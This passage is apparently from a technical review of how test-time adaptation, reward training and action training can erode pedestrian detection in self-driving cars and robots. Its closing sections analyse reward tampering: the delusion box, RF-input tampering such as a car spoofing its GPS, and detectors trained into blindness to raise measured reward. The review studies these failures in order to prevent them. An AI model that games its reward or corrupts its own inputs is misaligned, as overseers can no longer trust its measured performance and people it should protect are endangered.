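| CoTTA, SegFormer | 75.7 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| CoTICA, SegFormer | 75.7 | 79.2 | 77.6 |

The result in the first row would be the most dangerous in practice, because a developer who tested Tent for only one round would see a gain of almost ten points. By the tenth round, the network would be 21 points worse than if it had never adapted. CoTTA was stable here, although it failed on the streams of Press and colleagues. Ten rounds may be too few to show the same decline.

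CoTICA changes how the system handles uncertain pixels. A fixed confidence threshold treats all classes alike, so CoTICA calculates a threshold for each class in each image. It groups the pixels by predicted class, takes a value $\phi$ from the upper part of each group's confidences, and combines it with a general threshold of 0.99:

$$\tau = 0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1\,\phi$$

If $\phi$ is 0.6 for "person", the threshold is about 0.95. Pixels below the threshold get the average prediction over 14 altered versions of the image. The training loss also gives more weight to classes in which the model has had low confidence.

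On ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, night, rain and snow, the unadapted network scored an average of 56.7 over three rounds, compared with 55.7 for Tent, 58.6 for CoTTA and 62.9 for CoTICA. Lee and colleagues give the mean in their tables and show results by class only in a chart. They discuss confusions of sky with trees and of roads with sidewalks, but none involving people.

The design can also fail to catch mislabeled pedestrians, because it groups pixels by the class the model predicts. When the model labels a pedestrian as road, those pixels count towards the threshold for "road". If the model predicts "road" with high confidence, the system keeps the wrong label.

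Results also depended heavily on the starting model. A network trained on images from a video game scored 37.7 on ACDC without adaptation. Starting from it, CoTTA scored 36.6 in the first round and 35.1 in the third, which fits a loop in which poor labels lead to worse ones. CoTICA reached 39.9 and then fell to 39.4.

### Why motorway driving starves the model of pedestrians

A car on a motorway may go an hour without meeting a pedestrian. In that time, the weights that only pedestrian detection uses get no correct examples to reinforce them, while updates for cars and lane markings can change them. Most weak "pedestrian" signals will be false alarms from signs and posts, and training suppresses these signals. By the time the car leaves the motorway, its detector is less likely to recognise pedestrians.

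*BP-TTA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives motorways and residential streets as an example of this imbalance. Its experiments used corrupted photographs, ordered so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. With ten classes, the unadapted classifier had an error rate of 43.5%. Tent raised it to 84.4% and CoTTA to 81.1%, close to the 90% that random guessing would give.

Most of the harm was immediate. On the first corruption, the unadapted classifier had an error rate of 9.3%, while six adapting methods with different training rules had rates between 70.7% and 77.5%. A likely shared cause is that they recalculated the normalisation statistics from batches dominated by a few classes. If almost every image shows a car, normalisation removes some of what distinguishes a car. Tent's error rate then rose to 89% over the remaining corruptions, which is consistent with accumulating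 mistakes.

Huang and colleagues address this with a class-balanced memory that groups images by pseudo-label and keeps those that are recent and have low uncertainty. Before each update, the system limits the number of images from common classes and adds images of rare classes from memory. Balanced batches alone reduced the error rate to 25.6%. Adding a term that pulls each image's features towards a running average for its class reduced it to 21.8%.

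On a motorway, such a memory would keep replaying pedestrians from the last town. But it would hold only people the model had already recognised, with preference given to its most confident detections. It could also store a cyclist mislabelled as a traffic sign, and replaying that example could make the error worse.

### Controlling the share of each class

Amar and Lindenbaum's method, SCALAR, changes the pseudo-labels directly. It keeps the teacher's last 1,024 predictions and adds up the probability given to each class. It scales the classes so that the totals match a target, rescales each prediction so that its probabilities sum to 1, and repeats both steps five times. The adjusted predictions then supply half of the student's training loss.

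Suppose the teacher classifies four image regions as either car or pedestrian, giving three of them a pedestrian probability of 0.1 and the fourth 0.4. If the target is equal shares of the two classes, the adjusted probabilities converge to 0.4 for the first three and 0.8 for the fourth. If the fourth region shows a pedestrian, the adjustment has corrected a label that would have trained the model to miss that pedestrian. If all four show cars, training now teaches the model to label one car as a pedestrian and lowers its confidence that the others are cars.

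With the correct target of one pedestrian in four, the predicted probability of being a pedestrian would be about 0.16 for the cars and 0.53 for the pedestrian. The model would still classify the pedestrian correctly, and its predictions for the cars would be much less distorted.

The tests used streams with 1,000 classes. In the skewed streams, 50 classes supplied 84% of the images, and in the others, only 50 classes appeared. The table gives error rates, and those for absent classes come from the last of five passes.

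| Stream and speed of adaptation | No control | Equal shares | True shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, fast | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Skewed, slow | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| 950 classes absent, fast | 76.9% | 52.9% | 37.3% |
| 950 classes absent, slow | 44.2% | 48.7% | 42.6% |

When adaptation was fast, equal shares prevented collapse. Without any control, the fast-adapting model collapsed in two of three runs on the skewed stream and in one of two runs with absent classes. When adaptation was slow and already stable, equal shares increased the error rate, especially when most classes were absent. On the skewed stream, slow adaptation without any control did about as well as fast adaptation with equal shares, so lowering the learning rate may help as much as adding equal shares.

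The tests with absent classes used EATA without its penalty on weight changes. In the experiments of Press and colleagues, that penalty determined whether EATA succeeded or failed, so it is unclear how much SCALAR would add to the complete method.

If a system must assign a fixed share of its labels to pedestrians, it will label some things as pedestrians even on an empty motorway. These would most likely be posts, signs and shadows, and a detector trained on them could make the car brake unnecessarily. Using the true share would avoid this, but the researchers took it from the correct labels, which a car on the road would not have. The car would have to estimate the share by counting pedestrians with the same detector that may be missing them.

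A map could supply a rough target for pedestrians, low on motorways and higher in towns. The target should never be zero, because SCALAR multiplies each class's probabilities by a factor proportional to its target. A zero target would remove every pedestrian from the adjusted labels, including a driver standing beside a broken-down car on a motorway.

These methods would also need changes to work in a detector, where equal shares make no sense because most candidate boxes show background. Amar and Lindenbaum leave detection and segmentation to future work.

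### Online distillation from a larger model

A small network on a car can also learn from a larger one that is too slow to use for driving. The larger network's weights stay fixed, so the small network's errors cannot corrupt the labels it learns from. Houyon, Cioppa and colleagues tested this in *Online Distillation with Continual Learning for Cyclic Domain Shifts* (2023), using dashcam video that alternated between motorway and downtown driving.

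1. A small student network labels the pixels of every frame, at 30 frames per second.
2. A large teacher, trained on street scenes, labels one frame every three seconds.
3. The system stores these frames with the teacher's labels.
4. A copy of the student trains on 100 of them for about a minute, and its weights then replace those of the student in use.

The original version stores only the most recent frames. Even the larger memory in the experiment, which holds 250 frames, covers only 12.5 minutes at this rate, so a 20-minute motorway stretch would push out every downtown frame. Houyon and colleagues compared this version with a memory in which each new frame replaces a random old one. In the table, the first score in each pair is for 20-minute stretches of road and the second is for 40-minute stretches.

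| Where they measured mIoU | Recent frames only | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 23.4 / 24.2 | 25.5 / 25.0 |
| Within two minutes of a change of road | 19.8 / 18.2 | 23.6 / 21.1 |
| Earlier frames, from the other kind of road | 17.7 / 13.9 | 30.6 / 28.8 |

The student forgot even though it had a reliable source of labels. The average over the whole video hides much of this forgetting, because the student recovers after a few minutes in the new surroundings. But pedestrians reappear in the first minutes after the vehicle leaves a motorway, before the student has recovered.

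Random replacement helped less after long stretches of motorway driving, probably because few downtown frames stayed in memory. During 20 minutes on the motorway, 400 new frames enter the memory, and each downtown frame has about a 20% chance of surviving. On average, at most about 50 downtown frames would be left after 20 minutes, and about ten after 40. Reserving part of the memory for frames with pedestrians would prevent this, and the teacher's labels could identify those frames.

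Distillation from an earlier version of the student, which works well when detectors learn new classes, made the results worse here. Adding it to a similar replay method lowered the whole-video score from 25.2 to 18.7 with 20-minute stretches. The student began with untrained weights, so an earlier version had little worth preserving, and distilling from it held back the student's learning.

Houyon and colleagues had no human labels for the videos and scored the student by its agreement with the teacher. If both networks miss a pedestrian, the score counts that as correct, so the test cannot reveal errors the student has learned from the teacher. They also report no separate result for people.

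### Hostile data in the stream

An adapting model trains on whatever its sensors record, so someone who can influence those recordings may also be able to influence the model's weights. The effect could last after the car has driven on, whereas misleading input to a frozen model can cause an error only while the input is present.

Some of the safeguards against accidental errors should also limit errors caused by an attacker. A reset removes any change to the weights since the previous one, and a fixed teacher keeps such changes out of later labels. Filtering out uncertain images offers less protection, because a model can be confident and wrong. But the streams in these experiments contained bad weather, image noise and skewed classes, with no deliberate manipulation, so the accuracy gains do not measure how well any of these safeguards would work against an attacker.

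## Perception changed by training on reward or actions

Reinforcement learning trains a system on a score for how well it drove, without even the guesses about image contents that a self-labeling detector trains on. If this training updates the perception weights, it can cause reward-driven drift, a change in what the system detects that may or may not make it more accurate. Training on recorded actions carries a similar risk because a steering command contains little information about which objects were in view.

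### A lidar robot trained in three ways

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) presented JESSI, a network that steers a small wheeled robot among people. Its perception module takes the last five lidar scans and outputs ten possible people, each with a confidence, a position, a velocity and an uncertainty estimate. Its policy uses these outputs and some features of the latest scan to choose the robot's speed and turning rate.

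Training has three stages, all in simulation.

1. The perception module learns from scans for which the simulator supplies the true positions and velocities of people. This takes about 20 hours.
2. The policy imitates an existing planner for about ten minutes.
3. The robot trains by reinforcement learning for about seven hours. It earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person or 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. Smaller terms reward progress and penalise sharp turns and passing within 20 centimetres of someone.

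The total loss in the third stage is

$$L_{total} = L_{actor} + 0.5\,L_{critic} - 0.0005\,L_{entropy} + 0.05\,L_{perc}$$

The actor loss makes actions more likely if the return they led to, the sum of rewards over time, was better than expected. The critic loss trains the network to predict the return, and the entropy term keeps the policy trying different actions. The last term is an auxiliary perception loss, which compares the detected people with the real ones.

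Van Der Meer and colleagues ran this stage in three versions.

- In the joint version, gradients from all the losses reach the whole network, so both reward and truth shape perception.
- In the stop-gradient version, a block between policy and perception keeps the reward from changing the perception weights. The perception loss still trains them.
- In the frozen version, the perception weights stay as they were after the first stage.

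A stop-gradient passes its input through unchanged, $sg(x) = x$, but training treats the result as a constant, so $\partial\,sg(x)/\partial x = 0$. As *FineART* (2026) explains for a robot-arm model, the stop-gradient changes which weights receive a gradient without changing what the network computes.

In the joint version, the perception loss limits drift without ruling it out. Suppose the reward pushes down the raw score for one real person with a constant gradient $c$. The perception loss pushes it up with $0.05\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence, and the two balance at

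$$p = 1 - 20c$$

The confidence settles at 0.8 if $c$ is 0.01 and at 0.4 if $c$ is 0.03. If $c$ is 0.05 or more, there is no balance and the confidence falls towards zero. A real reward gradient would vary from moment to moment, but the example shows that the weight on the perception loss matters.

The table gives the results in two simulated test setups, one with corridors, doorways and crowds, and the other with more open space. Space compliance is the share of the route on which the robot stayed more than half a metre from everyone.

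| Version | Success, first / second setup | Collisions with humans | Space compliance | Seconds to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 94.2% / 99.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 90.1% / 89.7% | 18.25 / 20.55 |
| Stop-gradient | 94.9% / 99.8% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 88.2% / 87.5% | 17.88 / 19.82 |
| Frozen | 95.1% / 100.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 87.9% / 87.9% | 18.03 / 19.73 |

Letting the reward train perception raised space compliance by about two points in both setups and made little difference to success. Van Der Meer and colleagues read this as a slight improvement in social behaviour. The collision rates are too close to rank the versions. The paper doesn't report the number of test episodes or how much results varied between training runs. If there were 1,000 episodes, 0.3% would be three collisions.

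The joint robot drove more cautiously, keeping more distance and taking longer. This may be because it detected people better, or because training on the reward made the perception module place people nearer than they were. For a position with uncertainty $\sigma$ (in metres) and a constant reward gradient $c$, the perception loss would allow an error of $10\,c\,\sigma^2$. With $c = 0.1$, that is 9 centimetres for $\sigma = 0.3$ and 36 centimetres for $\sigma = 0.6$. Detection accuracy would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report it for any version after the third stage.

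Navigation scores are a poor measure of perception. In the second setup, the simulator represented obstacles as people standing still, and the pre-trained perception module sometimes failed to detect them. Two older policies, SARL and CADRL, relied on that module alone and hit these stationary people in 20.0% and 36.3% of episodes. The frozen version of JESSI used the same module and hit none, but its policy also receives lidar features directly, and a fixed rule rejects any movement that would overlap with a lidar point. A robot can therefore avoid a person it has mistaken for a wall. The simulated people also stepped around the robot during tests, which lowers the collision rate further.

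The experiment did not train the same network on reward without the perception loss, which would have been the most direct way to measure reward-driven drift. Two of the comparison policies learned from reward alone, but they used a simpler network with no module for people. The better of them, which shared JESSI's collision rule, had a success rate of 92.9% and a space compliance of 85.0% in the first setup. The gap between this policy and JESSI could be due to the simpler network as easily as to the training signal.

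### What a reward preserves

Training on reward preserves a distinction in perception only if the distinction affects the return. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the expected return when the system sees $x$ and takes action $a$. If $Q(x_1,a) = Q(x_2,a)$ for every action, a network can treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the same input without reducing the return. For example, $x_1$ might be a pavement with someone walking along it and $x_2$ the same pavement with no one on it. On most drives, the car does the same thing in both cases and earns the same reward.

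The gradient for the perception weights $\phi$ leads to the same conclusion. With perception output $f_\phi(x)$ and policy $\pi$, it is

$$\nabla_\phi J = E\big[A(x,a)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a \mid f_\phi(x))\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $A$ is the advantage, or how much better an action turned out than expected. If detecting the walker does not affect the choice of action, the gradient of $\log\pi$ is zero. If every action does equally well, the advantage is zero. A zero gradient does no damage itself, but it also does not correct the changes that updates for other situations make to the shared weights, as when detectors learn new classes. A critic helps somewhat because predicting returns requires it to distinguish a dangerous scene from a safe one, even when the best action is the same in both.

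Training on reward may preserve less information about a person than a detector needs, even when the person is directly ahead. Suppose the penalty for hitting someone is 0.5, as in JESSI, and braking reduces the reward by 0.01 through lost progress. Braking then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a collision is above 2%. A policy that learns this threshold will brake at a confidence of 0.03 as well as at 0.9, so training could let the confidence fall from 0.9 to 0.03 without reducing the reward. A separate emergency brake that triggers at a confidence of 0.5 would then stop responding to that person.

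Reward design can prevent some of this. JESSI's penalty for hitting a person is ten times its penalty for hitting an obstacle, so telling them apart improves its reward. With equal penalties, telling them apart would help only where people and obstacles behave differently, such as when a person might step sideways.

A planner's driving score may depend little on recognising pedestrians. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested TransFuser, a camera-based planner trained by imitation that also learns to map its surroundings from above. Removing its auxiliary perception losses lowered its driving score only from 83.6 to 82.6, while human drivers score 97.9.

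The paper's table of map accuracy omits pedestrians and static objects, but their combined score can be calculated from the mean. The mean intersection-over-union over seven classes is 36.4, so the seven scores add up to about 254.8. The five published scores add up to 254.7, which leaves about 0.1 for pedestrians and static objects together, and at most 0.7 after allowing for rounding. When the researchers trained the planner to match the features of a large pretrained vision model, its driving score rose to 89.0, but the combined score of the two omitted classes was still at most 1.2.

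Pedestrians tend to score low on this measure because they cover so few cells of the map that a small error in position can remove all the overlap. TransFuser also trains on a separate task of detecting road users, so it may detect pedestrians who are missing from the map. Still, its driving score rose by 5.4 points while its map contained almost no correctly placed pedestrians.

### Visual features after training on actions

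Developers usually build vision-language-action models by taking vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, and training them on robot movements. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) measured how this training affects the visual knowledge in OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters.

They asked a simulated robot arm to put a carrot on the board with a named picture, such as a yield sign. They also asked the vision-language model that OpenVLA was built from whether it could see the board and where the board was. The table gives success rates.

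| Picture on the board | Before action training | After action training | With feature alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Weather icon | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Public information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Comparing a robot arm's actions with a model's answers to questions is risky, since the arm could drop the carrot even when its model recognises the right board. The researchers kept the movements simple to limit this problem. Performance on colour was unchanged, which also suggests that most of the other losses are in recognition rather than movement. The researchers attribute the difference to colour helping a robot choose what to pick up, whereas traffic signs rarely appear in robot data.

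They also tested the features by training a linear classifier on them to sort photographs into 100 classes. With OpenVLA's features, the classifier was 79.88% accurate before a final round of training on 1,400 demonstrations and 77.48% accurate after it. This small drop reflects only that round, because the starting model had already trained on a large body of robot data.

Their remedy, feature alignment, adds a loss that keeps the network's features $u_j$ for each image patch close to the features $z_j$ of a frozen vision model:

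$$L = L_{action} - \frac{0.2}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos(u_j, z_j)$$

With this loss function, the linear classifier's accuracy rose to 82.13%, above its level before the last round, but recognition of traffic signs stayed at 0.28. Overall accuracy can thus hide a failure on one class, as mAP can. A system could likewise lose its ability to recognize pedestrians if its driving data seldom include them.

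Alignment worked better on the middle layers of the main network, where it combines image and text, than on the vision encoder that first processes the image. On tests with new objects and instructions, success was 0.61 when the middle layers were aligned and 0.55 when the vision encoder was. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that most of the damage occurs in the middle layers. A developer who checked only the vision encoder could miss it.

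Freezing the vision encoder cut success to between 0.01 and 0.05 in every test, compared with 0.23 to 0.81 for ordinary training. JESSI did well with frozen perception, probably because its module had already learned to find people in the same kind of lidar scans. A general vision model has had no similar training for a robot arm.

### Blocking the action signal

Many newer robot models add an "action expert", a smaller network that reads the vision-language model's features and produces smooth movements. The expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients do little to help the pretrained network and can damage it. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) proposed a training method with three parts.

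1. A stop-gradient keeps the action expert from changing the pretrained weights.
2. The pretrained network learns to predict the same movements as a sequence of discrete symbols. This adapts its features to the robot without gradients from the expert.
3. The pretrained network also goes on training on general image-and-text data, including tasks in which it has to draw boxes around objects.

The expert reads the pretrained network through attention. Its queries $Q_a$ select from the network's keys $K_b$ and values $V_b$, and the stop-gradient applies to both:

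$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_a\,sg(K_b)^\top\big)\,sg(V_b)$$

This expression leaves out the expert's attention to its own features. Driess and colleagues argue that the stop-gradient makes sense only together with the second part, because the expert would otherwise have to work with features learned without any robot data. When they froze the pretrained network completely, the robot scored 0% at folding shirts.

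π0, an earlier model without this protection, ignored an instruction to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of rubbish instead. It needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the protected model to clear a table about as well. The protected model also followed instructions better when putting objects in a drawer. On a set of tabletop tasks, the difference was within the margin of error (0.55 ± 0.09 compared with 0.49 ± 0.09). According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), the later model π0.6 uses the same method and keeps its ability to follow instructions.

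These tests measure instruction following and task success, so they give only indirect evidence about vision. The stop-gradient was also not always necessary, because the pretrained network could follow instructions well without it when it kept training on general image-and-text data.

A stop-gradient would also not have prevented the losses in OpenVLA, because that model has no action expert. It learns to predict discrete action symbols directly, and Driess and colleagues deliberately let that training signal through. For a car, the equivalent precaution would be to block the planner's gradient and keep training perception on labelled pedestrians, much as JESSI's stop-gradient version does with simulated people.

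### A driving policy in fog and darkness

*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) is the closest test of reinforcement learning and visual features in driving. Jones et al. used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict its surroundings and trains a policy on the predictions. They replaced its image encoder with a pretrained vision model, either DINOv2 or CLIP, and froze the new encoder, trained its last quarter, or trained all of it.

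The car drove on a simulated highway with 40 other vehicles. It earned reward for distance and lost reward for collisions and unnecessary steering. Training took place only in bright, clear weather, where the fully trained DINOv2 encoder was among the best. Fully trained encoders still worked in moderate fog and rain, but their driving collapsed in the strongest test, which combined darkness with dense fog. The return with a frozen DINOv2 encoder fell by 6% in the moderate test and 33% in the strongest.

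The researchers then checked how well each encoder's features could still classify ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell as they trained more of the encoder and was very poor when they trained all of it. Across encoders, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with driving return in the strongest test and −0.22 with return in clear weather. These correlations are rough because they come from at most seven configurations, but the return in clear weather plainly did not reveal the damage.

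DreamerV3 trains its encoder to reconstruct images and predict what will happen next, as well as on reward, so the result is harder to attribute to reward alone. The result is also more worrying, because even training to reconstruct the scene did not preserve the encoder's general visual features. The highway had no pedestrians, so the experiment cannot show whether the car would still have recognised one.

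### Situations that training rarely visits

In reinforcement learning, the policy partly determines its own training data. A simulated car encounters only the situations its own driving leads to, whereas a labelled dataset contains the same pedestrians however badly the detector performs.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this with computer games. A pretrained model may play the later parts of a game well, but fine-tuning starts with the earlier parts, and the model's skill at the later parts deteriorates before it reaches them. They found that this was common and often catastrophic. In NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game, standard methods for retaining knowledge helped raise the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 to more than 10,000 points.

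The same mechanism could plausibly affect pedestrian detection, although their experiments did not involve pedestrians. Suppose a child runs into the road in one simulated drive out of 1,000. The chance that the first 500 drives of fine-tuning include no such event is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. During those drives, the network's response to running children can decay, as pedestrian detection can on a long motorway drive.

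The policy can also make such events rarer. A car that learns to prefer fast roads will meet fewer pedestrians, and a robot that learns to avoid crowds will see fewer people at close range. In a game, the player eventually reaches the later levels and can relearn them, but a car may go back into service before it has met another running child.

Developers can counter this by starting simulated drives in the rare situations. Each of JESSI's training scenes contained five people, so its results do not show what happens when people rarely appear.

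### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

By contrast, *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that in language models, online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own current outputs, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on given answers.

One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does, so it may disturb the rest of the network less than supervised training. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, and only that answer earns a reward of 1. The average gradient on the answer's raw score is $p(1-p)$ with reinforcement learning and $1-p$ with supervised training. When $p$ is 0.9, these gradients are 0.09 and 0.10, but when $p$ is 0.01, they are 0.0099 and 0.99.

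By the same arithmetic, if a detector gives a crouching pedestrian a probability of 1%, training on reward corrects it only a hundredth as much as training on a label would. Training on reward may therefore repair less damage to perception, although it may also cause less.

The findings from language models do not directly contradict those of Jones and colleagues, who did not compare reinforcement learning with supervised training. A model trained by reinforcement learning can forget less than one trained by supervised fine-tuning and still forget a great deal. Also, a language model's reward usually depends directly on its answer, whereas a driving reward depends on a detection only through its effect on the car's movements.

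More direct evidence comes from driving. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a detector in the CARLA simulator with a reward based on four safety rules, which covered collisions, following distance, unnecessary braking and progress. They compared this reward with one for accurate bounding boxes and with a mixture of the two. "Priority" objects in the table are those in the car's lane and moving in the same direction, because only these affected the safety scores. The detector was trained only in clear weather.

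| Training signal | Priority, clear | Other objects, clear | Priority, fog | Other objects, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate boxes | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Safety rules | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

With the safety rules alone, the detector was far more accurate on the objects that mattered for the score and somewhat less accurate on the others in clear weather. The mixture gave most of the gain without the lower accuracy on the others. The table has no scores from before fine-tuning, so the lower figure of 0.58 may reflect a smaller gain rather than a loss. The results in fog are surprisingly uneven for a detector rewarded for accurate boxes, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

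The method also uses more information than an ordinary reward contains. When a wrong box contributes to a broken safety rule, the algorithm trains on the correct box instead, with more weight for worse violations. This is in effect supervised training. The safety rules provide no correction for errors that don't break them.

Fan and colleagues included 50 types of pedestrian in the simulator but did not score them separately. Someone waiting at the kerb is outside the car's lane, so they get no priority until they step into it, and by then the car may have too little room to stop. A better rule could give priority to anyone who might enter the lane within the next few seconds. In simulation, the reward could account for those people even if the detector missed them, because the simulator records their positions. A reward based on the car's own perception would leave them out.

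## Rewards computed from the system's own perception

On a real road, no simulator records where everyone is. If developers want to penalise a car there for endangering people, they need something that works out from sensor data that a person was present, and the cheapest candidate is the detector already on the car. Using it creates a possible route to distortion:

1. Training adjusts the system's weights to raise its measured reward.
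2. The penalties for endangering people depend on the system's own detections.
3. Training can change those detections.

When a system's reward is computed from its own perception, training can raise the measured reward by making the system stop detecting people. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how strong this incentive is or whether developers build cars that compute rewards this way.

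### What blindness earns

Suppose a car gets 10 points for each trip, loses 2 for braking for a pedestrian and loses 1,000 for hitting one. In one trip out of 100, the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. A car that detects every pedestrian averages 10 − 2/100 = 9.98 points per trip. A car that detects no pedestrians never brakes for them, and its average depends on who or what records the collisions.

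| How the developers count collisions | Detects everyone | Detects no pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| An independent source records them | 9.98 | 0 |
| Only the car's own detector records them | 9.98 | 10 |
| As above, but a collision ends the trip and forfeits its 10 points | 9.98 | 9.90 |
| A safety driver prevents them all, at no cost to the score | 9.98 | 10 |

The same sum works for a car that misses only some pedestrians. Let $m$ be its miss rate in conflicts and $r$ the share of the resulting collisions that an independent source records. If the trip still counts after a collision, the average reward is

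$$R = 9.98 + (0.02 - 10r)\,m$$

When the car's own detector is the only source, $r$ is 0 and each extra miss raises the reward slightly. But the effect reverses once $r$ exceeds 0.002, or one collision in 500, and even a crude crash sensor would do better than that. The table's third row shows a further protection, because losing the trip reduces the reward by more, on average, than never braking increases it. For collisions, then, the argument holds only if the reward is calculated unusually carelessly.

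Close passes are a more realistic worry. They involve no impact, so a crash sensor doesn't register them, and the car completes its trip. If the developers subtract 5 points for passing too close to a pedestrian, and only the car's detector can identify a close pass, a car that fails to detect the pedestrian avoids both this penalty and the one for slowing down.

### Safety drivers and quiet batches

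A safety driver protects pedestrians during testing but can also remove the collision penalty from the training signal. If the car lost more than 2 points for each intervention, detecting people would again earn more than missing them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) discuss a related problem with public safety statistics in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A safety driver who takes over readily shortens the distance driven between interventions and may lengthen the distance between collisions, so Knox and colleagues suggest reading the two figures together.

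An independent penalty also gives no training signal on trips without a conflict. If 1% of trips involve a conflict with a pedestrian, about 37% of 100-trip training batches contain none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In those batches, a car that detects every pedestrian gets the same reward as one that detects none.

False alarms make this worse. In a batch without a conflict, the car loses 2 points with no benefit every time it brakes for a supposed pedestrian, so the batch favours a less sensitive detector. Batches with a conflict correct this on average, but an unlucky run of batches without one could make the detector less sensitive first. With 500 trips in a batch, the share of batches without a conflict falls to 0.7%.

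### The delusion box

In 2011, well before anyone trained cars in this way, Ring and Orseau proposed a thought experiment about systems that corrupt their own observations, called the delusion box. In Hibbard's presentation of it (*Model-based Utility Functions*, 2012), an agent chooses both an ordinary action and a function $d$ that rewrites what it observes at each step. The environment sends an observation $o_e$, and the agent receives $d(o_e)$. A reinforcement-learning agent's observation includes its reward, so the agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 whatever happens in the environment.

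Let $P$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $\bar r P + (1-P)$. The agent therefore prefers the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.9$, the threshold is about 91%. Ring and Orseau argue that exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as necessary, though Hibbard notes that their arguments fall short of complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also expect agents that seek a goal or try to predict their observations to use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently.

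Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from a learned model of the environment instead of directly from observations. For example, he cannot see or hear his dogs but is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in his mental model. Similarly, a car could keep counting a pedestrian who has walked behind a van.

This works because of how the agent chooses its model. It takes the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations, given a prior probability $\rho(q)$:

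$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Utility does not appear in this formula, so a model that omits pedestrians is not favored for yielding higher utility. In effect, Hibbard puts a stop-gradient between the reward and the model. A car that trains its perception weights on reward lacks this separation. Hibbard demonstrates the approach on two simple examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

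### Tampering with the reward's input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways an agent could corrupt its reward. It could change the reward function, for example by editing the program that computes it. It could also corrupt the information that goes into the reward function, which the paper calls RF-input tampering. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

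The main example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent observes only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal. Visiting a special square adds a fake diamond to that view. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal. For a car, the equivalent would be putting a picture of an empty road in front of its own camera.

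Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to tamper when it relies on the same observations as its reward function, because it needs accurate information to act well. This protection fails in the trip example because knowing where pedestrians are only helps the car avoid penalties, and there are no penalties without the detections.

Everitt and colleagues examine two remedies. The first is a history-based reward, which depends on everything the agent has observed and done. In the grid, designers could give this reward only for one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is impractical, since anyone who can specify the right route could program it directly. A weaker version might still help in a car. Developers could penalise any drive in which a tracked pedestrian vanishes from open road, although this would not protect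 a person the detector never found.

Hibbard's remedy, a belief-based reward, depends on the agent's internal estimate of the world, so further training can break it. Suppose one version of a model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1), and the next version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that uses these numbers would now encourage the opposite behaviour. An update to a car's perception could do the same to any reward computed from its embeddings, which is a reason to use outputs with a fixed meaning, such as labelled boxes.

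A belief-based reward differs from the reward in the trip example in how the system's beliefs are trained, though both rewards depend on what the system believes is there. Training a model to predict its sensor readings encourages it to represent the pedestrian, who will show up in the next lidar scan, whereas training it only on reward provides no such incentive.

Another remedy restricts the agent's actions. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that could alter its sensors so that they always report a win. The paper proposes a rule that permits an action only if the agent's prediction of the reward it will observe agrees with the prediction implied by its beliefs about the value of the resulting position. An agent about to alter its sensors is nearly certain of observing a win but has no comparable reason to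 think it has won, so the rule forbids the action. However, the rule would not block a training step that changes a car's detector, because that step is not one of the car's actions.

### Drift without a plan

All these agents choose actions because of the reward they expect. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that existing agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Training can make a detector stop detecting hazards without that capability, even if the car has no representation of its detector, its reward or the possibility of deceiving anyone, as long as its weights can affect the measured reward.

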